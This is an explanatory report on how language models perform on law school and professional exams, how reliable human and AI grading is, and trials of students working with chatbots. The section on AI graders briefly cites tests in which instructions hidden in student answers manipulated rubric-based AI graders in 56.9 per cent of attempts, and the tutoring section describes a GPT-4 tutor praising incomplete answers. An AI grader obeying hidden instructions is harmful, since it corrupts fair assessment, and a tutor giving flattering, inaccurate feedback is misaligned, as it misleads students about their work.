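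The bunched scores on LegalBench may mean that models have stopped getting better at law, or that the test has run out of questions a better model could answer, as happens when the remaining items are ambiguous or have disputed answers. The leaderboard alone doesn't show which explanation is right. LegalBench also has no long stories with hidden issues, so a plateau there would not mean that models have stopped improving on issue-spotter exams.

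The Maryland result suggests that OpenAI's models did not improve nearly as much on law finals between April 2025 and April 2026 as they had in the previous year and a half. Sixteen grades are too few to show whether the models improved a little, stayed the same or got worse.

It also cannot be carried forward to the models that people now use. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 since then, and no professors appear to have published grades for any of them on law school finals. Han and colleagues tested no GPT-6 model either. The Maryland group plans to continue in future semesters, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*

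Developers are promoting their newest models with tasks other than law school exams. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents a version of GPT-6 Astra set up for law firms, and focuses on legal research and on completing a piece of legal work from start to finish. These tasks may matter more to lawyers than exams do, but they don't include a comparison with a class of students who answered the same question, which made the law school tests useful.

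### Expert examiners in India and Poland

In two studies of 2025 models, qualified examiners marked long answers outside the American law school system. Neither study included an OpenAI reasoning model, so the results cannot be compared directly with the Maryland grades. However, both studies include the examiners' reasons, which the Maryland grades lack.

#### India's Advocate-on-Record exam

Only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case in India's Supreme Court. To become one, a lawyer must practise for four years, train for another and pass an exam. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* tested models on three papers from the 2023 exam. Five certified advocates marked each model's script alongside that of the year's top scorer. They weren't told which was which, though some suspected a machine had written some of the scripts. The table shows their average marks.

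| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 59.5 | 41.3 | 81.6 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |

The study compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best candidate in the country, a demanding standard, and the model matched that candidate on ethics. On the paper on leading cases, four of the five graders put the human ahead by 12 to 18 points and the fifth gave the two scripts equal marks. These marks contradict the study's claim of a statistical tie on that paper.

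The graders' complaints were consistent. The models padded their answers with tangents and basic principles, which some graders called "slop", instead of choosing the points that mattered most. They also left out important authorities. One discussion of curative petitions, the last means of asking the Supreme Court to correct its own final judgment, omitted the controlling case, *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra*. Other answers appealed to "the principles of natural justice" without explaining how those principles applied to the question. GPT-4's answer about the driveway had a similar gap.

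Some of the padding came from the researchers' prompts, which told the models to "be verbose" while keeping the marks for each question in mind. The exam asks mostly about procedure, ethics and known cases, so it tests how well candidates choose what is relevant more than whether they can find an issue hidden in a set of facts.

In the same study, Gemini beat the top candidates' average on all four multiple-choice exams, by up to 25 marks. In 2025, models were still better at recognising a correct answer than at writing one.

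#### Poland's procurement appeals board

The Polish result was much worse. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and would-be members must write a judgment on an unseen case in two hours. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take this test under the same time limit, after the human candidates had finished. The official examining committee marked the judgments by its usual standards, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100.

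| Model | Committee's mark | AI judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed, and would have failed even with more points, because the committee disqualifies any judgment that contains a fundamental error. The researchers had built a system that searched past rulings and commentary for the models, which gave them an advantage over the human candidates, who worked from memory. All three models still got no points for their use of legal provisions.

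The committee's comments describe the weakness that this line of research began with. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue and invented a problem that the facts did not raise. It also confused a bidder's offer with the documents supporting it. Bielik misidentified the central issue too. Claude reached a largely correct result, but its reasoning was contradictory and it cited articles of the statute that do not exist. The appeal stated the bidder's complaint, so the issue was not well hidden.

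The same system was very good at finding facts, though it could not tell what an appeal was really about. GPT-4.1 was right about 98 per cent of the time when it extracted dates, fees and deadlines from about a hundred other cases.

The contrast with Maryland may be partly because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, although OpenAI released it in the same month as o3. The subject may also matter, since far less has been written about Polish procurement law than about American torts. ChatGPT had struggled with Hong Kong law for a similar reason. Han and colleagues' models also averaged lower on Chinese exam questions (60.2) than on American ones (74.0), though the Chinese questions may have been harder. The Polish study cannot separate these causes, and a reasoning model might have done much better on the same case.

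The right-hand column of the table shows the marks that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the three judgments when the researchers supplied it with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It would have passed them all comfortably. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions, where the committee had given none, and its marks for the best and worst judgments were five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee. The same polished prose had at first swayed the examiners too. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments initially looked legally valid even to the committee, which found the faults only on a closer reading.

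## How far can the exam grades be trusted?

Law professors disagree so much when grading essays that a single grade cannot show whether a model has improved from a B+ to an A-. The Polish examiners' change of mind about the three judgments was an extreme case of this common problem. But the disagreement is far too small to explain a move from the bottom of the class to the top.

The exam experiments have other weaknesses, and several of them make the model look better than it is. The early finding that ChatGPT missed issues is therefore more reliable than the later finding that newer models spot most of them.

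### Many graders, one essay

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays rather than from the graders or chance. It would be 1 if all graders gave each essay the same grade.

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, collected 80 answers to one Contracts question from 16 American law schools and had professors grade them all on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors and notes that they had no scoring guide. The correlation was .58 for a single professor's grades and .96 for the average of all the professors' grades. Klein and Hart called this high agreement, and it shows that the professors broadly recognised the same answers as good. But about two-fifths of the variation in one professor's grades came from something other than the quality of the essays.

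German graders who shared a rubric did little better. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of German case solutions, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers grade each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. The correlation for a single reviewer was .63. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 5.2 points on the German scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass mark of 4.

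Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every grader, a different grade"), sent 15 students' answers to a beginners' exam in administrative law to 23 graders. The graders had a model solution, but Hufeld deliberately did not tell them how to mark. Each answer got 15 or 16 grades, and the highest and lowest were 6.47 points apart on average. One answer got 2 points from one grader and 11 from another. Four answers had a failing average, yet 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

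The gap between the extremes grows with the number of graders, so a student would usually notice a difference smaller than 6.47 points. Two of Hufeld's graders picked at random would typically differ by about two points.

Some professors' grades are also more informative than others'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Noise in Law School Grading* describes a paper by Chilton, Joy, Rozema and Thomas, who measure this by how closely a professor's grades track each student's final average. A chatbot's result on one exam therefore depends partly on which professor graded it.

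### From B+ to A-

Suppose an older and a newer model each take one law school final, and both write answers that deserve exactly a B+ (3.3). The class average is also 3.3, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the grades spread, is 0.45. These figures are invented but roughly fit the University of Texas's grading rules. If the professor's grades are as reliable as those in the 1968 study, the grading error has a standard deviation of about 0.29, nearly three-quarters of the gap between a B+ and an A- (3.7).

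| Grade for an answer that deserves a B+ | Chance |
|---|---|
| A- or higher | 25% |
| B+ | 45% |
| B or lower | 30% |

If different professors grade the two models' answers, the newer model will get the higher grade about a third of the time even if its answer is no better. A rise from B+ to A- on one exam is therefore weak evidence of progress.

Averages are much more reliable than single grades. Over eight exams with eight graders, the error in the average falls to about 0.1, and the error in the difference between two such averages is about 0.15. A rise of 0.4 would be hard to explain by grading error. By this measure, the gap of about 0.1 between o3 and GPT-5.5 at Maryland could easily be due to grading error, but the jump from GPT-4-turbo to o3 is far too large for that.

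The example uses a reliability figure for a single question, and grades on a full exam with several questions should be more reliable. But the example also leaves out differences between exams and between a model's own attempts, which add noise.

### What else moves a grade

Most of the experiments took only one answer per exam from each model. GPT-5 found the issue of merger in one answer about the satellite dishes and missed it in the next, so a grade depends partly on which answer the researchers got. If a model finds an issue seven times out of ten, only one of two attempts will find it about 42 per cent of the time. On average, this variation doesn't raise or lower the models' grades.

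Graders who know that a chatbot wrote an answer could mark it too harshly or too generously. Some of the Hong Kong graders, for example, hoped that ChatGPT would fail. This bias should affect judgments of quality more than findings of omissions, because a grader's attitude doesn't change which rules the answer contains. The lack of blinding at Stetson therefore does little to weaken the finding that GPT-4 left out rules.

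Length and polish probably raise a model's grades. In Klein and Hart's study, an answer's average grade correlated .56 with its length and .25 with its handwriting quality. Two people without legal training also graded the essays, and their average grades correlated .63 with the professors'. In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) found that essays with legal jargon tended to get high grades and those with composition errors low ones. A language model writes long, clean answers full of legal vocabulary, so it may get credit unrelated to the issues it found. If so, the first ChatGPT's C+ is more likely too high than too low.

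Graders don't reward style alone, however. A student who discusses more issues needs more words, so length is partly a sign of better coverage. The insurer Lawyers Mutual describes a study in which first-year students with stronger admission records outscored classmates who wrote just as much. In another study, whose abstract appears in Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins*, law professors preferred language models' answers to those of fellow instructors. Length, clarity and other features of style explained only part of that preference.

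A rubric also limits how many marks an answer can gain by being long. The leading models in BenGER commonly wrote more than 2,000 words but got no more than half marks for applying the law and for depth.

A model that saw a problem and its solution in training may reproduce the list of issues without spotting any of them, which can only raise its score. New finals, like those at Minnesota and Maryland, reduce this risk. BenGER contains 581 cases that a German law journal had published and 15 that the researchers wrote themselves. The three leading models scored 67 to 69 out of 100 on the new cases and 59 to 62 on the published ones, the opposite of what memorising would produce. But the cases also differ in difficulty, and Nagl and colleagues do not treat the new ones as a clean control. Barros and colleagues have now published their property problems, so a future model's success on them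 will be weaker evidence than GPT-4's failure was.

Because the exams were graded on a curve, ChatGPT's grades depended on how well the other students did. Minnesota's strong students lowered them, and a weaker class would have raised them. When nearly every student misses an issue, missing it has little effect on a curved grade, so even an A+ does not show that an answer covered every issue.

### Counting the issues

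The first ChatGPT got a B in Constitutional Law at Minnesota, although it found only one of the five issues in the issue-spotting question. The grade also covered 25 multiple-choice questions and other essay work, so the number of issues found is a much better measure of issue spotting.

Even the grade on a single issue-spotter may not show whether a student missed an issue or analysed the issues poorly. In the supermarket problem, the student who found three of the four issues scored 12 out of 20. Another student could get the same score, and so the same grade on the curve, by finding all four issues and earning 3 points on each for stating the rule but applying it thinly and reaching no sound conclusion.

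A count also leaves graders less room to disagree. A second reader can check the text to see whether an answer raises the shop's liability for its cleaner, for example, and the result doesn't depend on how the rest of the class did. Handwriting and elegant prose should also matter less.

Graders seem to agree more when they have a detailed points scheme. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) compared graders of a German public law exam who had such a scheme with graders who did not. According to Nagl, the spread between graders was 2.94 points with the scheme and 5.25 without it. But lawyers can still disagree about yes-or-no items. When attorneys judged such items for answers to American legal research questions, their agreement was only .64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

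There is also evidence against grading answers item by item. Nagl describes an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which attorneys graded legal work that researchers had prepared at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared two answers and picked the better one, their choices matched the intended order almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely matched it. Nagl replies that the three levels differed in every respect at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics capture that well. This is a fair reply for issue spotting, but comparing whole answers may still be the better test of overall quality.

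Counts of spotted issues need care too. A grader has to decide whether a passing mention is enough, as when GPT-4 listed equitable conversion among five points without saying that this doctrine decided the case. A long list of possible issues would also score well unless the scoring penalises wrong ones, as it does in *LexIssue*. Linn and colleagues also found that students got high grades for writing about major issues rather than minor ones, so a good count has to give the major ones more weight.

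### Language models as graders

A language model could solve some of these problems, since it can mark the same answer many times at little cost. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had ChatGPT grade his Contracts exam after releasing his grades. He was surprised by how closely its grades matched his, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*.

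Posner later co-wrote a larger study, *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026). It compared grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 with professors' grades on 205 students' answers to four finals from leading American law schools, in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The correlation ranged from .78 to .93 when GPT-5 had the professor's detailed rubric, and from .66 to .80 when it was simply told to grade. Asking GPT-5 for a separate score on each element of the rubric did not improve agreement.

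*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of unpublished German student work. The table gives the results for GPT-5 when it had both a rubric and a sample solution, and when it had neither. The study used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so its figures are not directly comparable with the American correlations.

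| Exam | Answers | With rubric | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American finals | 205 | .78 to .93 | .66 to .80 |
| German public law | 16 | .91 | .58 |
| German criminal law | 71 | .60 | .31 |

The .91 in public law equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used his rubric, but it is based on only 16 answers.

A high correlation does not make a grade correct. Nagl points out that a grader who gave every answer three points too many would still have a perfect correlation. Something like this can happen in practice. The University of Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* lists the grades that people and three AI tools gave to 140 practice exams. The human graders failed 32, and the AI tools failed 29, 24 and 13. The figures don't show who was right, but the choice of tool could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes.

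Human grades are also an imperfect standard. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by both the professor and GPT-5. When one professor regraded a question, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, though the difference could have been chance. Posner argues that an exam has a range of reasonable grades, and that human graders get tired and let the first papers they read influence how they grade later ones.

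Professors who use these tools disagree about whether they or the AI should grade first. In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both the Minnesota experiment and the grading study, advises professors to grade alone and then look for discrepancies with the AI's grades. He thinks students expect a human grader and that it would be unfair to switch without their agreement. Jack Graves of Syracuse University lets the AI grade first and spot-checks the results, because he is sure it is more consistent than he is. Some students might not mind AI grading. In the University of Passau's *Evaluation der KI-Korrektur*, 34 of 50 survey respondents wanted only AI to mark their practice exams in future. But students could also exploit an AI grader. Nagl cites tests in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based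 AI graders in 56.9 per cent of attempts.

#### Can an AI grader notice a missing issue?

A rubric lets a grader find an omission without redoing the work. If it includes "Petra's refusal of the cast", a model grading the exam only has to check whether the answer discusses the cast, which is much easier than noticing the issue in the story without a cue, as the student must.

Without a rubric, the model has to spot the issues itself, and its agreement with the professors falls in every row of the table. Nagl cites research showing that language models without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the models can answer themselves. A model that overlooks the rule about third persons when it writes about Abe's driveway would probably also fail to notice when someone else's answer omits it.

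A rubric doesn't help graders assess an issue that its author did not foresee. Posner warns that detailed rubrics leave less room to reward creative or unexpected answers. AI graders may be especially likely to favour the usual view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models graded in or near the majority's range.

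The correlation of .93 also comes from students' answers, so it does not validate the AI graders that many legal benchmarks use to score other models. In BenGER, the main AI grader had a reference solution and a general rubric. Its scores had a correlation of .76 with the human reviewers' scores on answers written by people, but .64 on answers written by language models. It also agreed with the reviewers less about whether an answer had identified the issues when a language model had written it.

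## Do law students analyse problems better with a chatbot's help?

Law students usually produce better legal work with a recent chatbot than without one, and they finish sooner. The gain depends on the model, the task and the student. No trial appears to have counted the legal issues students spot with and without help, so the evidence on issue spotting is indirect.

The grades discussed so far are for chatbots working alone. A lawyer who uses a chatbot still reads the file, decides what to ask and takes responsibility for the result, so for legal practice it matters more how well the two perform together. Most of the evidence on this comes from four trials run between 2023 and 2025. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors behind the first ChatGPT exams at Minnesota, worked on all four, and most of the participants studied at his university. Later trials improved on earlier ones, but because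 of this overlap they do not independently confirm one another's results.

### Exams with and without GPT-4

In the earliest trial, Choi and Schwarcz compared students' results on law exams taken with and without GPT-4. According to JD Journal's *AI’s Impact on Law Students’ Exam Performance* (2023), the trial involved 48 students from a course on insurance law and an introductory course on American law. They sat a final exam without AI, and a selected group then trained in using GPT-4 and sat another exam with its help. GPT-4 improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal, while those at the top did worse.

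The size of these effects is uncertain. JD Journal reports an average gain of 29 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, a gain of 45 points for the weakest students and a loss of about 20 for the strongest. Legal Cheek's *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (2023) gives the same three numbers as plain percentages. A student who scored 40 out of 100 unaided would score 85 with a gain of 45 points, but 58 with a gain of 45 per cent. Choi and Schwarcz's abstract has no figures, so it doesn't settle which is right. The loss for the strongest students may also be smaller than either outlet suggests, because *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes it as no effect or a slightly negative one.

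A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate this levelling. Some students do badly on a first exam because they were unlucky with the questions or the grader, and they tend to do better on the next one whatever help they get. Students who were lucky on the first exam tend to do worse on the next. This could explain part of the gap between the weak students' gains and the strong students' losses.

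The essay result matters most for legal analysis. With basic prompts, GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student, so its suggestions could add little to an average student's essay. But Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 working alone with the best prompts did better than the average student who had access to it. The students may have prompted it less skilfully than the researchers did, or replaced good passages with weaker ones of their own.

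Schwarcz's explanation for why the strong students did worse with the chatbot applies directly to issue spotting. JD Journal quotes him as saying that people who are given an issue already framed "sort of lose the cognitive mindset of independently assessing it". The trial did not test this, but a capable student could plausibly miss an issue this way that she would have found alone.

### Four tasks for a junior lawyer

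Choi and colleagues ran the next trial in the summer of 2023, using the kind of work that new lawyers do instead of exams and assigning GPT-4's help at random. They began with 60 Minnesota students and replaced the 22 who dropped out with students from a waiting list, and 59 students completed the experiment. After about two hours of video training, each student did four tasks at home, two with GPT-4 and two without. In the training, they were told to assess each assignment for themselves before asking GPT-4 about it.

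The professors graded the work anonymously, with a rubric and no curve. In the table, grades are on the usual four-point scale.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a lawsuit | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| House-painting contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

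GPT-4 saved time on every task, from 12 per cent on the memo to 32 per cent on the contract. It made much less difference to quality. Only the contract improved by clearly more than chance would produce, and the gain was about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+.

The instructions probably favoured speed over quality. They told students to imagine a client who was worried about fees, and to stop as soon as they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Students also received a flat $300 however long they took. A student who reached an acceptable draft sooner with GPT-4 therefore had good reason to stop rather than use the time saved to improve it.

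The memo was the task closest to a law school analysis, and the chatbot helped least with it. Students read four court cases and advised a company whether to put a warning label on a product containing an allergen. With only about 30 students in each group, the results were consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.3 grade points to a gain of nearly 0.2, which rules out a large improvement.

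#### A flatter class

To find out who benefited, the professors compared each student's grades across tasks. Two students who were a full grade point apart on another task were on average 0.66 points apart on the complaint without GPT-4 and 0.16 apart with it. On the contract, the gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.19. Weaker students nearly caught up with stronger ones, who gained little or nothing.

This is better evidence of levelling than the exam study, because luck affects the comparison group as well. But it depends on the assumption that all the tasks predict one another equally well, since the two groups did different tasks unaided. The handbook section cannot show whether levelling occurred, because even without GPT-4, students' grades on it had almost no relation to their other grades.

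Before they knew their grades, the students ranked the tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped, with the contract first and the memo last. Their ranking exactly matched the order of the measured gains in quality.

### A reasoning model and a research tool

A trial in October 2024 suggests that GPT-4's own limits, rather than the students', explain much of its small effect on quality. The trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the legal research tool Vincent AI with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did two assignments with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two with no AI, and graders marked the work blind.

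LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent each raised overall quality on four of the six assignments, o1-preview by 10 to 28 per cent and Vincent by 8 to 15 per cent. Both improved a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a motion to combine two cases. According to Law360, o1-preview also improved a persuasive letter, and Vincent improved an email to a client. Neither improved a non-disclosure agreement.

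Students also worked faster with the tools on five of the six assignments. In the published version of the study, their productivity on those five rose by 50 to 130 per cent.

Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, explains that the graders scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Most of the improvement was in the last three, which language models produce easily. But o1-preview also improved the analysis on three assignments, the strongest evidence from any of these trials that a chatbot can help students reason about a legal problem.

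Accuracy improved much less. o1-preview raised it on one assignment, the analysis of a complaint, where a single document contained everything the students needed. Vincent lowered it on one assignment. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented statements, compared with three for Vincent and four for students using no AI. A student using o1-preview could therefore hand in a deeper analysis that was also more likely to rest on something false.

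The effect on strong students also changed. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the newer tools helped everyone, including high performers. He thinks a more capable model can help more people because a weak one is of little use to someone who is already good.

### Taking the chatbot away

A student who produces better work with a chatbot may not understand the problem well enough to defend her analysis in a meeting. In autumn 2025, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, tested this with about 100 second- and third-year students. They published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*.

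All the tasks concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to a movable object when it changes hands. They resemble the promise about satellite dishes, but they bind the next owner of an object rather than of a house. Few students would have known this law already. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the stages.

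| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarising the rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

The early-AI group wrote better memos on the new facts than the comparison group did, although neither had AI for that task. The professors had predicted, and registered in advance, that the early-AI group would do worse once it lost Gemini, because they expected those students to have put less effort into the reading. On the multiple-choice questions, they found no sign that early use of AI had harmed comprehension.

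News reports put the gain at nearly 60 per cent, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes this as an improvement in overall performance. The figure seems to refer to the first memo, which the students wrote with Gemini. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports an improvement of 50 to 70 per cent on that memo but gives no percentage for the later, unaided one.

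#### How unaided was it?

The second memo did test application, because students had to find the strengths and weaknesses in a client's position, recommend arguments and answer the other side's. But they could consult the summary they had written earlier, and the early-AI group had written theirs with Gemini. That group could therefore still use some of the chatbot's output after losing access to it.

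When the professors compared students who had written equally good summaries, those who had used Gemini no longer had an advantage. Schwarcz concludes that Gemini had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over. However, better notes would produce the same result even if the students had understood no more. The closed-book questions come closer to separating the two explanations, because students answered them without notes. But six questions are a coarse test, and they showed only that using Gemini did no harm, which is weaker evidence than a benefit would be.

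Readers of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) raised a different objection. One argued that 75 minutes was too short for the comparison group to absorb the sources, so the trial had compared AI-assisted reading with hurried reading. A co-author replied that the sources ran to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the comparison group took 69 minutes on average, which he took as a sign that students had enough time. But an average so close to the limit could equally suggest that they did not, because many students must have worked almost to the end. The AI group took about 61 minutes. The team does not know how the students divided their time between reading and writing.

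How the students used Gemini probably matters as much as whether they used it. Their instructions were to upload the sources, ask for a summary of the rule, read the sources to check it and ask follow-up questions. The professors had also divided the project into small steps, so no student could ask Gemini to do all of it at once. The co-author accepted that this was artificial and said it might be one reason for the good result. A student who pasted in the client's problem and copied out the answer might have learned much less.

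The trial lasted three hours, so it cannot show the effects of working with a chatbot's help for years. Schwarcz considers the long-term effect on lawyers' skills the biggest risk, and says there are no data on it.

#### Polishing a good memo

In the last stage, when everyone revised the second memo with Gemini, weak memos got better and strong ones often got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects, though he calls this speculation, that students were tired and short of time and accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer.

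Random error in the grades could explain some of the pattern. A memo graded generously in the third stage would tend to get a lower grade the next time, even if Gemini had changed nothing, and a memo graded harshly would tend to get a higher one. Every student used Gemini for the revision, so there was no group revising by hand to show how large this effect was. The finding that early use of AI helped doesn't have this problem, because the professors assigned that help at random.

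Midwest Frontier AI points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer Google's best model when the study came out. A better model might do less damage to a good memo, but a tired student would still have to notice any damage.

### Why some students and tasks gain more

A simple model accounts for much of the difference between students. If a student adopts most of what the chatbot writes, her grade moves towards the grade the chatbot would get alone. When the chatbot writes B work, a C+ student gains and an A student loses, but when it writes A work, almost everyone gains. The model predicts both the near-equal grades on the GPT-4 complaints and the gains that even strong students made with the newer tools.

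The model explains the 2026 revisions less well, because Gemini was stronger than GPT-4 but still seems to have made good memos worse. Revision is an unusual task, however, because the student has already done the analysis and the chatbot may change the exact meaning of her sentences. The same student might have benefited from using Gemini to look for a counterargument before writing.

The differences between tasks are harder to explain. GPT-4 helped most when students had to write a familiar kind of document from supplied material. They were given the elements of each legal claim for the complaint and the main terms for the contract. The client memo required them to work out what four cases meant for a new situation, which is closer to applying law to facts, a step GPT-4 did badly in law exams. A reasoning model should be better at that step, and o1-preview improved the analysis in half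 of the assignments it was used for.

The two trials had different results for contracts. Contract drafting gained the most from AI help in the 2023 trial, but the only contract task in the 2024 trial showed no gain in quality. The documents, students, tools and graders all differed, and with one contract in each trial, there is no way to tell which of these explains the different results. Broad claims that AI helps with litigation but not with contracts therefore rest on very little evidence.

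### Did anyone count the issues?

None of the published results separates the issues that students spotted from the quality of what they wrote about them. The exam study reported scores, the 2023 trial gave each piece of work one grade, and the 2026 trial reported scores for each memo. The 2024 trial scored analysis separately from style, but a score for analysis combines finding an issue with discussing it well.

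Most of the assignments also gave students few legal issues to spot. Students drafting the complaint knew which three claims to bring, and the allergen memo asked about a warning label. Even in the 2026 trial, students applying the rule to new facts already knew which rule to use. They still had to notice whether each fact helped or hurt the client, which is a real part of legal analysis, but it comes after the step GPT-4 got wrong in the story about the driveway. One commenter on Leiter Reports suggested that the 2026 results may apply mainly to tasks like these, where the student is given the framework, and less to work in which a lawyer has to build one to suit the situation.

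AI can also direct a reader's attention without writing any analysis. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI-written summaries and some with passages that AI had highlighted. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 per cent. It could help a student notice an issue she would have missed, but it could also draw her attention away from an important sentence that the software hadn't highlighted.

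The supermarket problem shows why it would be informative to count the issues students find. Suppose a student working alone finds three of the four issues but misses the cleaner, while a chatbot finds three but misses the doctor's advice about the cast. If she lists her own issues before reading the chatbot's answer, she can end up with all four. If she starts from the chatbot's three headings, she may overlook the cast and end up with three, including the cleaner, which she would have missed on her own. Her essay could be better written in both cases, and a single grade for quality might not show that she had missed the cast.

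The students in the 2023 trial learned to assess an assignment before turning to GPT-4, which is the safer order. But the trial did not compare them with students who opened GPT-4 straight away, so it could not show whether the order matters. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same story without labelling its legal issues, vary only when each group may open the chatbot, and have a grader check the answers against a list of the issues.

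## Can a chatbot teach law students, and how should they be examined?

A recent chatbot can answer a law student's question about as well as a good professor, at least when a short answer is enough. There is much less evidence that it can teach a student to spot legal issues, because the main studies of chatbots as law tutors tested the quality of their replies, not what students learned. Law schools also have to decide how to examine students who can get an A-range essay from a chatbot, and some have banned AI from nearly all graded work.

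### A tutor that praised wrong answers

Alimardani and Jane designed SmartTest, their GPT-4 chatbot for Wollongong's criminal law course, to question students instead of lecturing them. They wrote each exercise, along with an answer guide that students couldn't see. SmartTest compared students' replies with the guide, and they instructed it to respond to wrong replies with a hint, not the solution. Students used it in tutorials in late 2023, over five test cycles, for up to ten minutes at a time. Their tutors went through the correct answers afterwards in case the chatbot had misled anyone.

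The researchers read the conversations and counted those with at least one error, meaning wrong information, confusing feedback or a failure to correct the student properly. In the problem scenarios, students had to work out whether the prosecution could prove an offence in a short invented case.

| Cycle | Type of question | Conversations | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
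| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short-answer, with some analysis | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Short-answer, a few words each | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

Overall, 46 per cent of the conversations about problem scenarios contained an error, against 16 per cent of those about short-answer questions. The type of question probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because Alimardani and Jane also improved their instructions from cycle to cycle, and in the last two cycles SmartTest led the conversation by asking a series of questions.

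Some of the errors were misplaced praise. In a scenario about a stolen bicycle, a student listed three elements of larceny without tying any of them to the facts. SmartTest replied "Excellent job!" and applied the elements to the facts itself. In another conversation, a student typed "yay" in response to praise for an earlier answer, and SmartTest accepted it as the correct answer to its next question, which was about sentence reductions.

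Even the last cycle had an unforeseen fault. One question asked for two aims of sentencing, rehabilitation and *specific* deterrence. When two students answered "rehabilitation" and then "deterrence", SmartTest told them they were right. It corrected students who began with "deterrence" or gave both words together. The researchers had tested various replies beforehand, but not that sequence.

SmartTest also often gave away the next step, a problem that the error count leaves out and that matters more for issue spotting. Once a student had explained that a bicycle is something that can be stolen, SmartTest asked whether this one belonged to somebody else, the next element of larceny. The student then only had to answer the question, not think of it. In Anna's case, a tutor like this would ask about Leo's injury before the student had noticed Leo. Stricter instructions reduced the problem,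 and it eased further when the exercises became short questions.

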